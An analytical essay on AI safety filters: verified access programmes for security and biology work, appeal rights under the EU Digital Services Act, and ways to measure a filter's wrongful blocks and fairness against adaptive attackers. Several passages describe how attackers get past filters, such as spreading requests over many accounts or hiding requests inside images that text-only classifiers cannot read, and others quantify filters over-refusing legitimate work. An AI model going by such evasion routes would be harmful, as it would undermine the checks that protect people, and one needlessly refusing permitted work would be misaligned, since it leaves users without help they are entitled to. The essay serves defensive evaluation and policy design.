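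Partial help is one such way. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what happens when a user asks for working attack code for a published flaw, to check that a repair has worked. The standard model might block the chat, or it might decline to write the attack but offer a tool that checks for vulnerable versions, rules for spotting attacks in logs, or a document explaining the repair. For a newcomer who wanted to know whether their website was safe, the version checker may be better than what they asked for. An expert who needs to see the attack fail still doesn't have the code to do so. A careless misuser doesn't get the attack code either, so partial help mostly reduces the errors that affect newcomers, not those that affect experts. A fallback like Fable 5's does much the same.

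Explaining a block helps people who would otherwise give up. In OpenAI's example, the user is told that the chat "was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk" and is given a suggestion to rephrase and a link to the access programme. A company should explain the category and the help still on offer, but not the exact words that caused the block, because an adversary would then know what to remove. The category alone tells an adversary very little they didn't know.

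### Can rewording make an honest user look like an attacker?

A filter can probably mistake an honest user who rewords a blocked request for an attacker probing it, because both send several versions of the same suspicious question in a row. OpenAI's notice invites people to reword blocked requests.

OpenAI can restrict a user or a whole organisation after repeated flags. According to its cybersecurity documents, if a business gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access, including customers who never sent anything suspicious. Anyone who needs access restored before the seven-day period ends has to contact support. OpenAI says it is still calibrating these systems and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

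OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) adds that the company considers "past or repeat violations" when deciding on a penalty. None of these documents explains whether a reworded retry counts as a new flag.

Suppose three flags in a day restrict an account. An honest newcomer whose attempts each have a 60% chance of being flagged has about a 22% chance of being restricted after three tries. A practised adversary who has cut the chance of each flag to 10% has only a 0.1% chance of being restricted after three requests, but about an 89% chance after sending 50 that day. Counting flags therefore works well against people who need many exchanges, though an adversary can avoid much of its effect by spreading requests over many accounts. It also restricts some newcomers who have only one question but don't know how to phrase it.

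A company could keep most of the benefit by counting repeated attempts at one task as a single incident and warning people before restricting them. An attacker could exploit the first change by disguising many tasks as one, so it would need a limit. OpenAI already describes human review before a restriction for individual users of businesses that supply identifiers. That review would be worth extending to cases where a whole organisation is about to lose access.

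### How verified access works at OpenAI

Verified access means looser filters for people who prove their identity or profession. A passport or business registration is harder to fake than a typed claim of authorisation. Typed claims also seemed to make refusals more likely in Campbell and colleagues' study.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In May it added a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model trained mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded the programme in August, when many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. The expansion created two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks, including penetration testing, where someone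 tries to break into a system with its owner's permission.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. They also have to give up password sign-in, and could permanently lose their account if they lose their keys and recovery codes. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval, and OpenAI's overview gives no target decision time.

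Individuals who pass the checks now get less in return than they did with earlier models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. On the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI reduces refusals only for organisations with Red. An independent researcher who has passed every check therefore faces the same filter on those models as someone who has passed none. Approved users can still encounter blocks, and they have to turn Daybreak on before it takes effect.

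### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
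| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Proof of testing expertise, background checks on staff | Authority to test such systems |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Individuals get better access from Anthropic than from OpenAI, because even Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest Mythos model, with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for this tier must also confirm that they use multi-factor sign-in and replace their access keys at least weekly. The requirements become stricter on 15 December 2026.

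Red Team Access has stricter requirements. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent client reference or similar document. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access with the US government.

The techtipsy engineer complained about this programme's ID check, its wait of several business days and the loss of any exemption from data retention. The engineer is right about the ID check. The target wait for Defense Access is two days, but that isn't guaranteed. The engineer is partly wrong about data retention. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal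 work. An individual with valuable code and no exemption still has to choose between keeping it private and getting access. OpenAI handles access and retention separately, so approval for Daybreak doesn't by itself bring an exemption from retention.

Waiting two days for approval is fine for planned work but too slow in an emergency. A company that finds an intruder on a Saturday night needs to have applied already, and a company that has never had an intruder may not know to apply in advance.

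### Who is left out, and could an adversary get in?

Both programmes favour people backed by institutions. Free users can't join either. A freelance penetration tester can't get OpenAI's Red tier or Anthropic's Red Team Access as an individual, and a new testing firm may have to wait until it is a year old. Both companies also restrict use on behalf of customers, so a business that sells an open-ended security assistant can't simply pass its access on to them. Anthropic says ordinary secure programming doesn't require verification, but techtipsy's account suggests at least one person doing ordinary programming triggered the filter anyway.

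An adversary could plausibly get into either programme. An identity check doesn't establish what someone intends, and organisations partly attest to their own security. A dishonest employee of an approved firm already has access, and thieves could target approved accounts, which is presumably why both companies require strong sign-in. Neither company reports in its programme description how many malicious applicants it has turned away or later removed.

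But imperfect verification can still be useful. In the original example with e at 0.5, blocking was worth it because one request in 100,000 was malicious. If verification cuts that to one in a million, blocking prevents an expected harm of only 5 but causes a loss of about 10, so the company should answer. Applicants also give their names, and most let the company keep records, which should deter people who plan to commit crimes. The calculation changes if looser filters let a single impostor do much more harm, so it makes sense to ask for more evidence at the higher tiers.

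Verified access can also hurt people who stay outside it. Suppose there are a million security requests, 10 of them malicious. If 800,000 of the honest ones move into a verified programme, the malicious share of the rest rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. With e at 0.95, blocking wasn't worth it before the move, but now it would prevent an expected harm of 25 and be worth it. The company has a reason to treat the remaining users more harshly even though their requests haven't changed, much as Hu and colleagues' subsidies could backfire once the company raised its bar.

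To avoid this, a company could commit to keeping the public filter unchanged when it opens a verified programme. It could also offer a lightly checked tier for people who want only defensive help with their own systems. OpenAI's Blue tier is close to this, and would be closer if it covered the newest models.

### Biologists have fewer ways in

Biologists have a weaker version of the same option. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology filter in August, it promised "trusted access pathways" for professional research. Its Life Sciences Verification Program existed by September, but IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes it as invite-only. Under Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants*, projects likely to run into the biology filter might also be eligible for exemptions, but applications closed on 2 August. Membership of the cybersecurity programme doesn't remove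 the biology safeguards.

OpenAI limits its life science programme to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. It is sensible to check those controls before helping with work on pathogens, but the limit also makes access for a graduate student or a small start-up depend on belonging to the right institution. When the possible harm is this large, the rule justifies high standards of proof, but not keeping the standards private or making people wait for an invitation.

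### Do users have a right to reasons and an appeal?

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people rights when an online service restricts them, but the rights depend on the type of service. The text published by the Council of the EU covers reporting and the reasons for restrictions. Article 20, *Internal complaint-handling system*, covers appeals to the company, and the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes the next step.

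| Protection | Services it covers |
|---|---|
| Proportionate enforcement that respects users' fundamental rights (Article 14) | All intermediary services |
| Published indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for automated moderation (Article 15) | Intermediary services, with an exception for most small firms |
| A clear and specific statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services, including online platforms |
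| An internal complaint system (Article 20) | Online platforms |
| Out-of-court dispute settlement (Article 21) | Online platforms |

A hosting service stores information at a user's request, and an online platform also spreads it to the public. Facebook is clearly both, but a chatbot is harder to classify.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* says that OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing risks to fundamental rights. ChatGPT's search has an average of about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations involve no search, and that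 the status of the chat function remains open. They see a case for including it in OpenAI's risk assessment as a "related system".

Classifying a service as a search engine doesn't clearly give its users a right to reasons, because the law doesn't say whether search engines are hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that they are, and that ChatGPT also hosts users' prompts because it stores them as part of the conversation. Other scholars object that the model, not the user, produces the text. Even on Lorente and Gardhouse's view, private prompts don't make ChatGPT an online platform, because it doesn't spread them to the public. Custom versions that users publish for others probably do make it one.

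As of December 2026, an EU user who loses a ChatGPT account over their prompts has a reasonable argument for a statement of reasons and a weaker one for a formal right of appeal. A user who is refused an answer to one question probably has neither argument. Article 17 covers suspending a service "in whole or in part", but calling one refusal a suspension is a stretch.

OpenAI offers more than this in some respects. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ordinary ChatGPT interface as a covered service and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. But OpenAI's general moderation policy says only that OpenAI "may notify" people of its reasons, whereas Article 17 would require a hosting service to give them.

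Appeals do correct many mistakes on social media. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Out-of-court bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes. As with Anthropic's account bans, the success rate of appeals doesn't show how often the original decisions were wrong.

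Appeals can also be slow. According to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a European Parliament question to the Commission, proceedings often went without a decision for more than 90 or 180 days. The document also cites the Act's ban on deciding complaints by purely automated means. That protection is valuable to someone who has lost an account, but someone whose question was blocked usually needs an answer the same day. A company could offer an immediate second check of blocked questions by a slower, more accurate classifier, and keep human review for lasting restrictions.

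## How should a filter's fairness be measured when adversaries adapt?

A filter can treat two groups equally in a fixed test and very unequally after its operator tightens it against attackers. A useful comparison therefore has to test the filter at a setting that withstands adaptive attacks, and measure how much the errors harm each person as well as how many messages the filter stops.

### Three kinds of equality that conflict

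Most tests of fairness between groups compare the groups on one of three measures. If false positive rates are equal, the filter stops the same share of each group's harmless messages. If false negative rates are equal, it misses the same share of each group's harmful messages. If precision is equal, a flagged message is equally likely to be harmful whichever group it came from.

A filter generally can't satisfy all three if the groups have different base rates. Suppose two groups send 1,000 messages each, and the filter has the same error rates for both.

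| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 200 | 40 |
| Harmful messages caught | 160 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Harmless messages stopped | 40 (5%) | 48 (5%) |
| Precision | 80% | 40% |

Precision is twice as high for group A because that group sends more harmful messages. To reach 80% precision for group B while catching 32 harmful messages, the filter could stop only 8 harmless ones, or about 0.8% of the group's harmless messages. The filter would then be six times as likely to stop a harmless message from group A as one from group B.

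The general rule comes from rearranging the formula for precision:

false positive rate = catch rate × [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

If two groups have the same catch rate and precision but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the filter never stops a harmless message. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in research on predicting reoffending. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved a similar result for numerical scores, with calibration in place of equal precision. Calibration means that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of the predicted outcome in every group. The paper notes that a yes/no classifier can have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups if it doesn't also have to meet an equivalent of calibration.

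For honest users, the false positive rate is the most useful of the three measures, because precision can change even when the filter treats them the same as before. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million conversations a day, precision fell from 2% to 1% when half the malicious users learned to evade the filter, although the filter stopped no more honest people than before. Precision among self-described nurses would rise if careless misusers started claiming to be nurses, but the filter would still stop honest nurses just as often. Precision is still worth knowing before a company bans someone because of a flag.

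An operator should compare false positives by who sent the message and false negatives by who gets hurt. If a filter misses more abuse aimed at one group than at another, the members of that group clearly lose, but it isn't obvious which honest person loses when the filter misses more abuse written by one group.

A company should publish its filter's false positive rates as well as the gap between them. It could close a gap between 1% and 9% by stopping 9% of everyone's harmless messages, which would help nobody.

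### Comparing groups at a setting that withstands attack

Suppose a filter blocks requests that score above 0.8. At that threshold, it blocks 1% of harmless requests from general users and 1% of those from security staff, and only 5% of known attacks get past it. But attackers who adapt get past it 60% of the time, and the operator has to lower the threshold to 0.5 to reduce that to 20%.

| Threshold (invented figures) | Known attacks that get through | Adaptive attacks that get through | General users' harmless requests stopped | Security staff's harmless requests stopped |
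|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 20% | 2% | 9% |

The filter looked fair at a threshold of 0.8 because security staff and general users had the same share of harmless requests above that score. But 8% of the security staff's harmless requests score between 0.5 and 0.8, compared with 1% of the general users'.

To measure a filter's fairness before a real attack, an operator could decide what evasion rate it can accept and have testers attack the filter at several thresholds. The testers would need to start afresh at each threshold, since an attack that fails at a stricter setting may need only a small change to succeed. The operator would then choose the loosest threshold that keeps evasion below the target and compare false positive rates across groups at that threshold. If no usable threshold meets the target, tightening the filter would stop more honest people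 without providing the protection the operator wanted.

A target such as "20% evasion" means little unless it describes the attackers, including how long they had, how many attempts they made and what they could see. The tests of GPT-5.6 showed that the same safeguards can fail against experts with inside access and hold against a low-budget automated search.

The same method prevents misleading comparisons between filters. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, in front of a small language model. One version blocked every prompt that scored at least 0.5 for harmfulness. A tiered version blocked only prompts that scored at least 0.9, let through those below 0.3, and had Jev check the language model's answers to the rest.

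| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Single threshold | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The tiered version seems much better for honest users, but it also answered more than twice as many harmful prompts as the single threshold. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned both versions to the same limit on wrongful refusals, the tiered one had only a modest advantage, which didn't appear consistently on held-out prompts. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from a looser setting.

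Their test used fixed lists of prompts, so we can't tell from it how either version would do against adaptive attackers. Even among fixed lists, the results varied widely. The tiered version answered 0.6% of the harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of blunt requests, and 18.5% of those from XSTest, which are harder to tell from harmless ones. An operator with a target of 5% would have met it on AdvBench but not on XSTest.

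Operators should also measure a setting on kinds of attack that they didn't use to choose it. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) showed how much this can matter when choosing between 44 language models. When they picked the safest model for each category of harmful request in hindsight, it never gave a harmful answer. When they picked it using only other categories, as an operator would have to in advance, it gave harmful answers 11% of the time. The difference was only about 3 percentage points when they split the requests at random, so that the test requests resembled those used for choosing.

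They also found that the model with the lowest harm in the pool, which would have ranked first on harm alone, refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

### From requests to people

A false positive rate is measured per message, but some people send far more messages than others. If errors are independent, a person's chance of being wrongly blocked at least once is 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the false positive rate and n is the number of harmless messages they send. At a rate of 0.2%, that chance is about 18% for someone who sends 100 harmless messages and 86% for someone who sends 1,000.

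| Harmless requests a month | Average wrongful blocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 500 | 1 | 63% |

Errors usually aren't independent, because people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly. Suppose everyone sends 10 requests, and the filter wrongly blocks 20% of requests from one user in a hundred and none from anyone else. The average rate is still 0.2%. Fewer than 1% of all users are wrongly blocked, but each person in the unlucky group has an 89% chance of being blocked at least once. An operator that publishes only the average hides whether wrongful blocks are spread across many users or concentrated on a few. It could instead publish the share of honest users the filter stops at least once a month and the share it stops five times or more.

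The same number of wrongful blocks can also set some people back much more than others. Suppose an experienced user and a newcomer are each wrongly blocked once a month. The experienced user gets help 95% of the time, after two minutes, and otherwise loses an hour's work. The newcomer gets help only 30% of the time, after 15 minutes, and otherwise loses the same hour. The average loss is about 5 minutes for the experienced user and about 47 minutes for the newcomer, even though the filter has treated them identically. This average includes what people lose when they give up, which the social burden leaves out.

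Minutes are a poor measure of the worst outcomes. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), when someone tries to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) through ChatGPT, OpenAI now removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. These measures are easy to justify when someone is looking for such material, but if the system mistook an abuse survivor's questions for such an attempt, counting the result as one blocked message would badly understate the harm. Operators should publish separate figures for account restrictions and referrals to the authorities.

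### Benchmarks of harmless prompts

Researchers usually measure wrongful refusals with prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. XSTest, an early example, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. One safe prompt asks how best to choke an opponent in judo, and both of Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filters blocked it. The later OR-Bench is a much larger, machine-written collection that includes a subset chosen to be especially hard.

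A filter's measured false-positive rate depends heavily on how hard the test prompts are. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested two safety classifiers on hard and ordinary harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Their figures imply that WildGuard blocked about 78% of the hard prompts and 13% of the ordinary ones, while Llama Guard 3 blocked about 10% and 1%. These tests can show which classifier blocks more harmless prompts, but not how often either would wrongly block a particular company's users.

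Developers can also train on public prompts, so a model may pass an old benchmark without getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Some research from 2026 uses material closer to what real groups send, such as the students' requests in Campbell and colleagues' study and the AFRIGUARD requests that native speakers checked. But XSTest is still used, and it supplied all of Cognetti and Krishnamachari's harmless prompts.

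A benchmark of 250 harmless prompts is too small to detect the error rates that matter in ordinary use. A filter that stops none of them could still have a false positive rate as high as about 1.2%. A tester would need roughly 12,000 harmless messages from each of two groups to reliably tell a rate of 0.2% in one from 0.4% in the other.

Scoring also introduces errors. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used a list of phrases to detect refusals, and it flagged three of the unfiltered model's answers to harmless prompts. One of the three was a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. They also read 40 answers that had been scored as harmful and found that six were safe.

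### Live traffic and appeals

Real traffic has the right mix of subjects and users, but nobody has labelled it. When harm is rare, an operator can still estimate the false positive rate by labelling a fairly small sample of the requests the filter stops. Suppose a group sends a million requests and the filter stops 3,000. If reviewers read a random 300 of those and find 240 harmless, about 2,400 of the stops were mistaken. Nearly all of the million requests were harmless, so the false positive rate is about 0.24%.

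Misses are much harder to find this way. In the chatbot example, the tightened filter still missed 25 malicious conversations among a million a day. Reviewers would have to read about 40,000 conversations to find one, and might not recognise it if it was well disguised. Tests with hired attackers are a better way to measure misses.

Live traffic also leaves out people who have stopped asking. If security staff learn to avoid a subject or move to another company's model, their measured false positive rate can fall even if the filter hasn't improved. An operator could partly check for this by resubmitting a fixed set of harmless requests each month and by tracking whether people return after being wrongly blocked.

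Appeals data takes even less work to collect, because users find the mistakes themselves, but some groups appeal much more often than others. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 messages from experienced users, who appeal 20% of the time, and 3,000 from newcomers, who appeal 5% of the time. If every appeal succeeds, the company records 200 mistakes against experienced users and only 150 against newcomers, even though newcomers had three times as many messages wrongly blocked.

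To correct for what its appeals figures miss, a company can review a random sample of blocks that nobody appealed. Even if it can't afford to do this every month, one audit would show how misleading those figures are.

### Requests with no agreed label

All these methods assume that reviewers can tell which messages are harmless, which they often can't for dual-use requests or posts containing reclaimed slurs.

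An operator could report a range for the share of blocks that were mistaken. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 blocked requests and agree that 400 were harmless and 300 harmful, but can't agree on the other 300. Then between 40% and 70% of the blocks were mistaken. If most of the disputed requests come from biologists, whether the filter seems fair to them will depend largely on how the operator labels those requests. Anthropic's narrower definition of a false positive, which excludes blocks on dual-use research, would put the biologists' rate near the bottom of the range.

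The definition also has to stay fixed when an operator compares its filter's results over time. If the operator starts counting a disputed category as harmful, the false positive rate will fall even though the filter still blocks the same people.

### Which refusals come from the classifier?

A company needs to know whether a refusal came from its safety classifier or from the answering model, because loosening the classifier won't help people the model itself refuses.

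Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier's blocks are easy to separate from the model's own refusals. A classifier that blocks a request typically returns a fixed message and never passes the request to the model, so a tester can count those messages and attribute the other refusals to the model. They did this for WildGuard in front of two open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests for each combination.

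| What the classifier read | Refusals by the classifier | Refusals by the model | Classifier's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request written inside an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row can't occur in real use, because an attacker doesn't supply the undisguised request. But a test program can supply it by accident if it stores only one version of each prompt, and Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in several published test programs. A developer relying on such a test would credit the classifier for its performance on input it would never receive.

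The first row can mislead anyone measuring fairness. The study's two text-only classifiers blocked no requests written inside images, harmful or harmless. A tester comparing groups of users who send images would find a false positive rate of zero for every group, which would look perfectly fair only because the classifiers couldn't read the images.

The classifier's share of refusals also isn't a measure of the protection it adds, since the model might have refused the same requests anyway. A tester has to run the system with and without the classifier to measure that protection. Zhang and colleagues did so with Pixtral, a model that often answers harmful requests written inside images. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a classifier, and 59% and 61% with the two text-only classifiers. A classifier that could read images reduced the success rate to 2%.

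The same comparison works for wrongful refusals. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the single-threshold system refused 27 of the 250 harmless prompts. Jev blocked 24 of them, and the language model refused the other three. The model also refused three without Jev, so the filter added all 24. A company that repeated this count for each group of users would know whether to adjust its classifier or retrain its model.

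### What OpenAI published about its image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. A model card explains how a developer trained and tested a model and where it performs badly. Developers have rarely published one for such classifiers, although platforms depend on these classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images.

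OpenAI's model card breaks down the results by the estimated age, race and sex of the children in the images. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often as images of children in the other groups.

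This is a difference in false negatives between groups of children who need protection, not between groups of people who upload images, so it can't show whose harmless family photographs the classifier flags. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the real gap depends on whether the test images resemble those in circulation, and that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. No competitor has published comparable figures, so OpenAI's classifier could be better or worse than the alternatives.

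OpenAI could catch more of the missed images by lowering the threshold for everyone, but that would also flag more harmless photographs. Lowering it only for images of Black children would require another model to guess each child's race, and would probably expose Black families to more false positives. Better training data could reduce the misses without these problems, though OpenAI depends partly on other organisations for that data.

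The published precision results are also relative, so they don't show what share of flagged images are false positives. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated from user-uploaded images that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number that showed abuse. Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is consistent with that reduction (1 / 0.52 is about 1.9). But a doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, which would be very different for human reviewers.

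Reviewers at one partner, fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two companies counted different things, and they may also have had different base rates. Suppose a hypothetical classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. About 90% of its flags would be correct on a service where one image in 100 shows abuse, but only about 8% would be correct where one in 10,000 does. In the second case, a million images would include 100 that show abuse, and the classifier would flag 90 of those along with about 1,000 harmless images. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) similarly warns that results from ChatGPT uploads may not carry over to other services, and reports OpenAI's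 view that experts still have to review what the classifier finds.

A model card should also explain what kind of evidence the classifier uses. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* contrasts models trained on real abuse images with tools that rely on indirect signs, and those tools can miss an image in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. A platform needs to know which kind it has bought to tell which images the classifier is likely to miss.

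### A short report that an operator could publish

An operator could fit the main results on one page and update that page whenever the filter changed. The table uses the same invented example of general users and security staff, with each person assumed to send 20 harmless requests a month.

| Measure (invented figures) | Before tightening | After tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got through, from skilled testers with 20 hours and ordinary access | 60% | 20% |
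| Harmless requests stopped, general users | 1% | 2% |
| Harmless requests stopped, security staff | 1% | 9% |
| General users wrongly stopped at least once a month | 18% | 33% |
| Security staff wrongly stopped at least once a month | 18% | 85% |
| Wrongly stopped users who got help within an hour | 70% | 55% |
| Wrongful refusals that came from the classifier | 40% | 75% |
| Stops that reviewers couldn't classify | 10% | 15% |

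The monthly figures assume that errors are independent, so a real operator should replace them with direct counts. The page would also need to state how many messages were reviewed, the margin of error, and what counts as a harmless request, and to report account restrictions separately.

A single column might show that security staff fare worse than other people, but only comparing the two columns can show that the response to an attack caused this. An operator that tightens a filter in an emergency can't recreate the earlier figures unless it has kept a sample of requests and the old version of the filter.

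### Privacy, attackers and groups without a name

To compare false positives by race, religion or profession, a company has to know these things about its users or guess them. Many people would reasonably refuse to tell a chatbot company their sexuality for a bias check, and a leak could endanger those who did. A company can avoid collecting most of this information by testing its filter on matched sets of harmless messages in different dialects or about different groups. These tests show which messages the filter wrongly flags, but not how many of them a real person sends or what happens after they are flagged. An outside researcher could study those questions by surveying volunteers and giving the company only totals, though the volunteers might not be typical users.

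Publishing a filter's weaknesses could also help attackers, since a low catch rate for one kind of image or language suggests where to try. Rodriguez and colleagues respond that hiding risks doesn't remove them, and that greater transparency has led to less racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. This is persuasive when attackers can test a filter freely and would find the weakness anyway, but less so for OpenAI's image classifier, which only vetted organisations can use directly.

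A sensible compromise would be for operators to publish false positive rates in full, since these do little to help attackers, and to share successful attacks and exact thresholds only with outside auditors. An operator could briefly delay publishing a serious gap in its catch rate while it worked on a fix, as long as it set the publication date in advance.

Some groups don't appear in any dataset, because no user profile records that someone is new to rewording blocked requests or has just been provoked. An operator can identify some of these people from what they do, for instance by comparing accounts in their first month with older ones. To study provoked users, a platform could follow both sides of real arguments, since it has the removed posts that outside researchers lack.

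An operator could also start with the filter's errors instead of with groups of users. It would find the 1% of honest users with the most wrongful blocks, publish how many they had, and have reviewers look for what those people have in common, which might be a profession or a dialect that nobody had thought to test. Even if reviewers can't recognise a shared trait, the operator would still know how badly its filter treats the worst-affected users.
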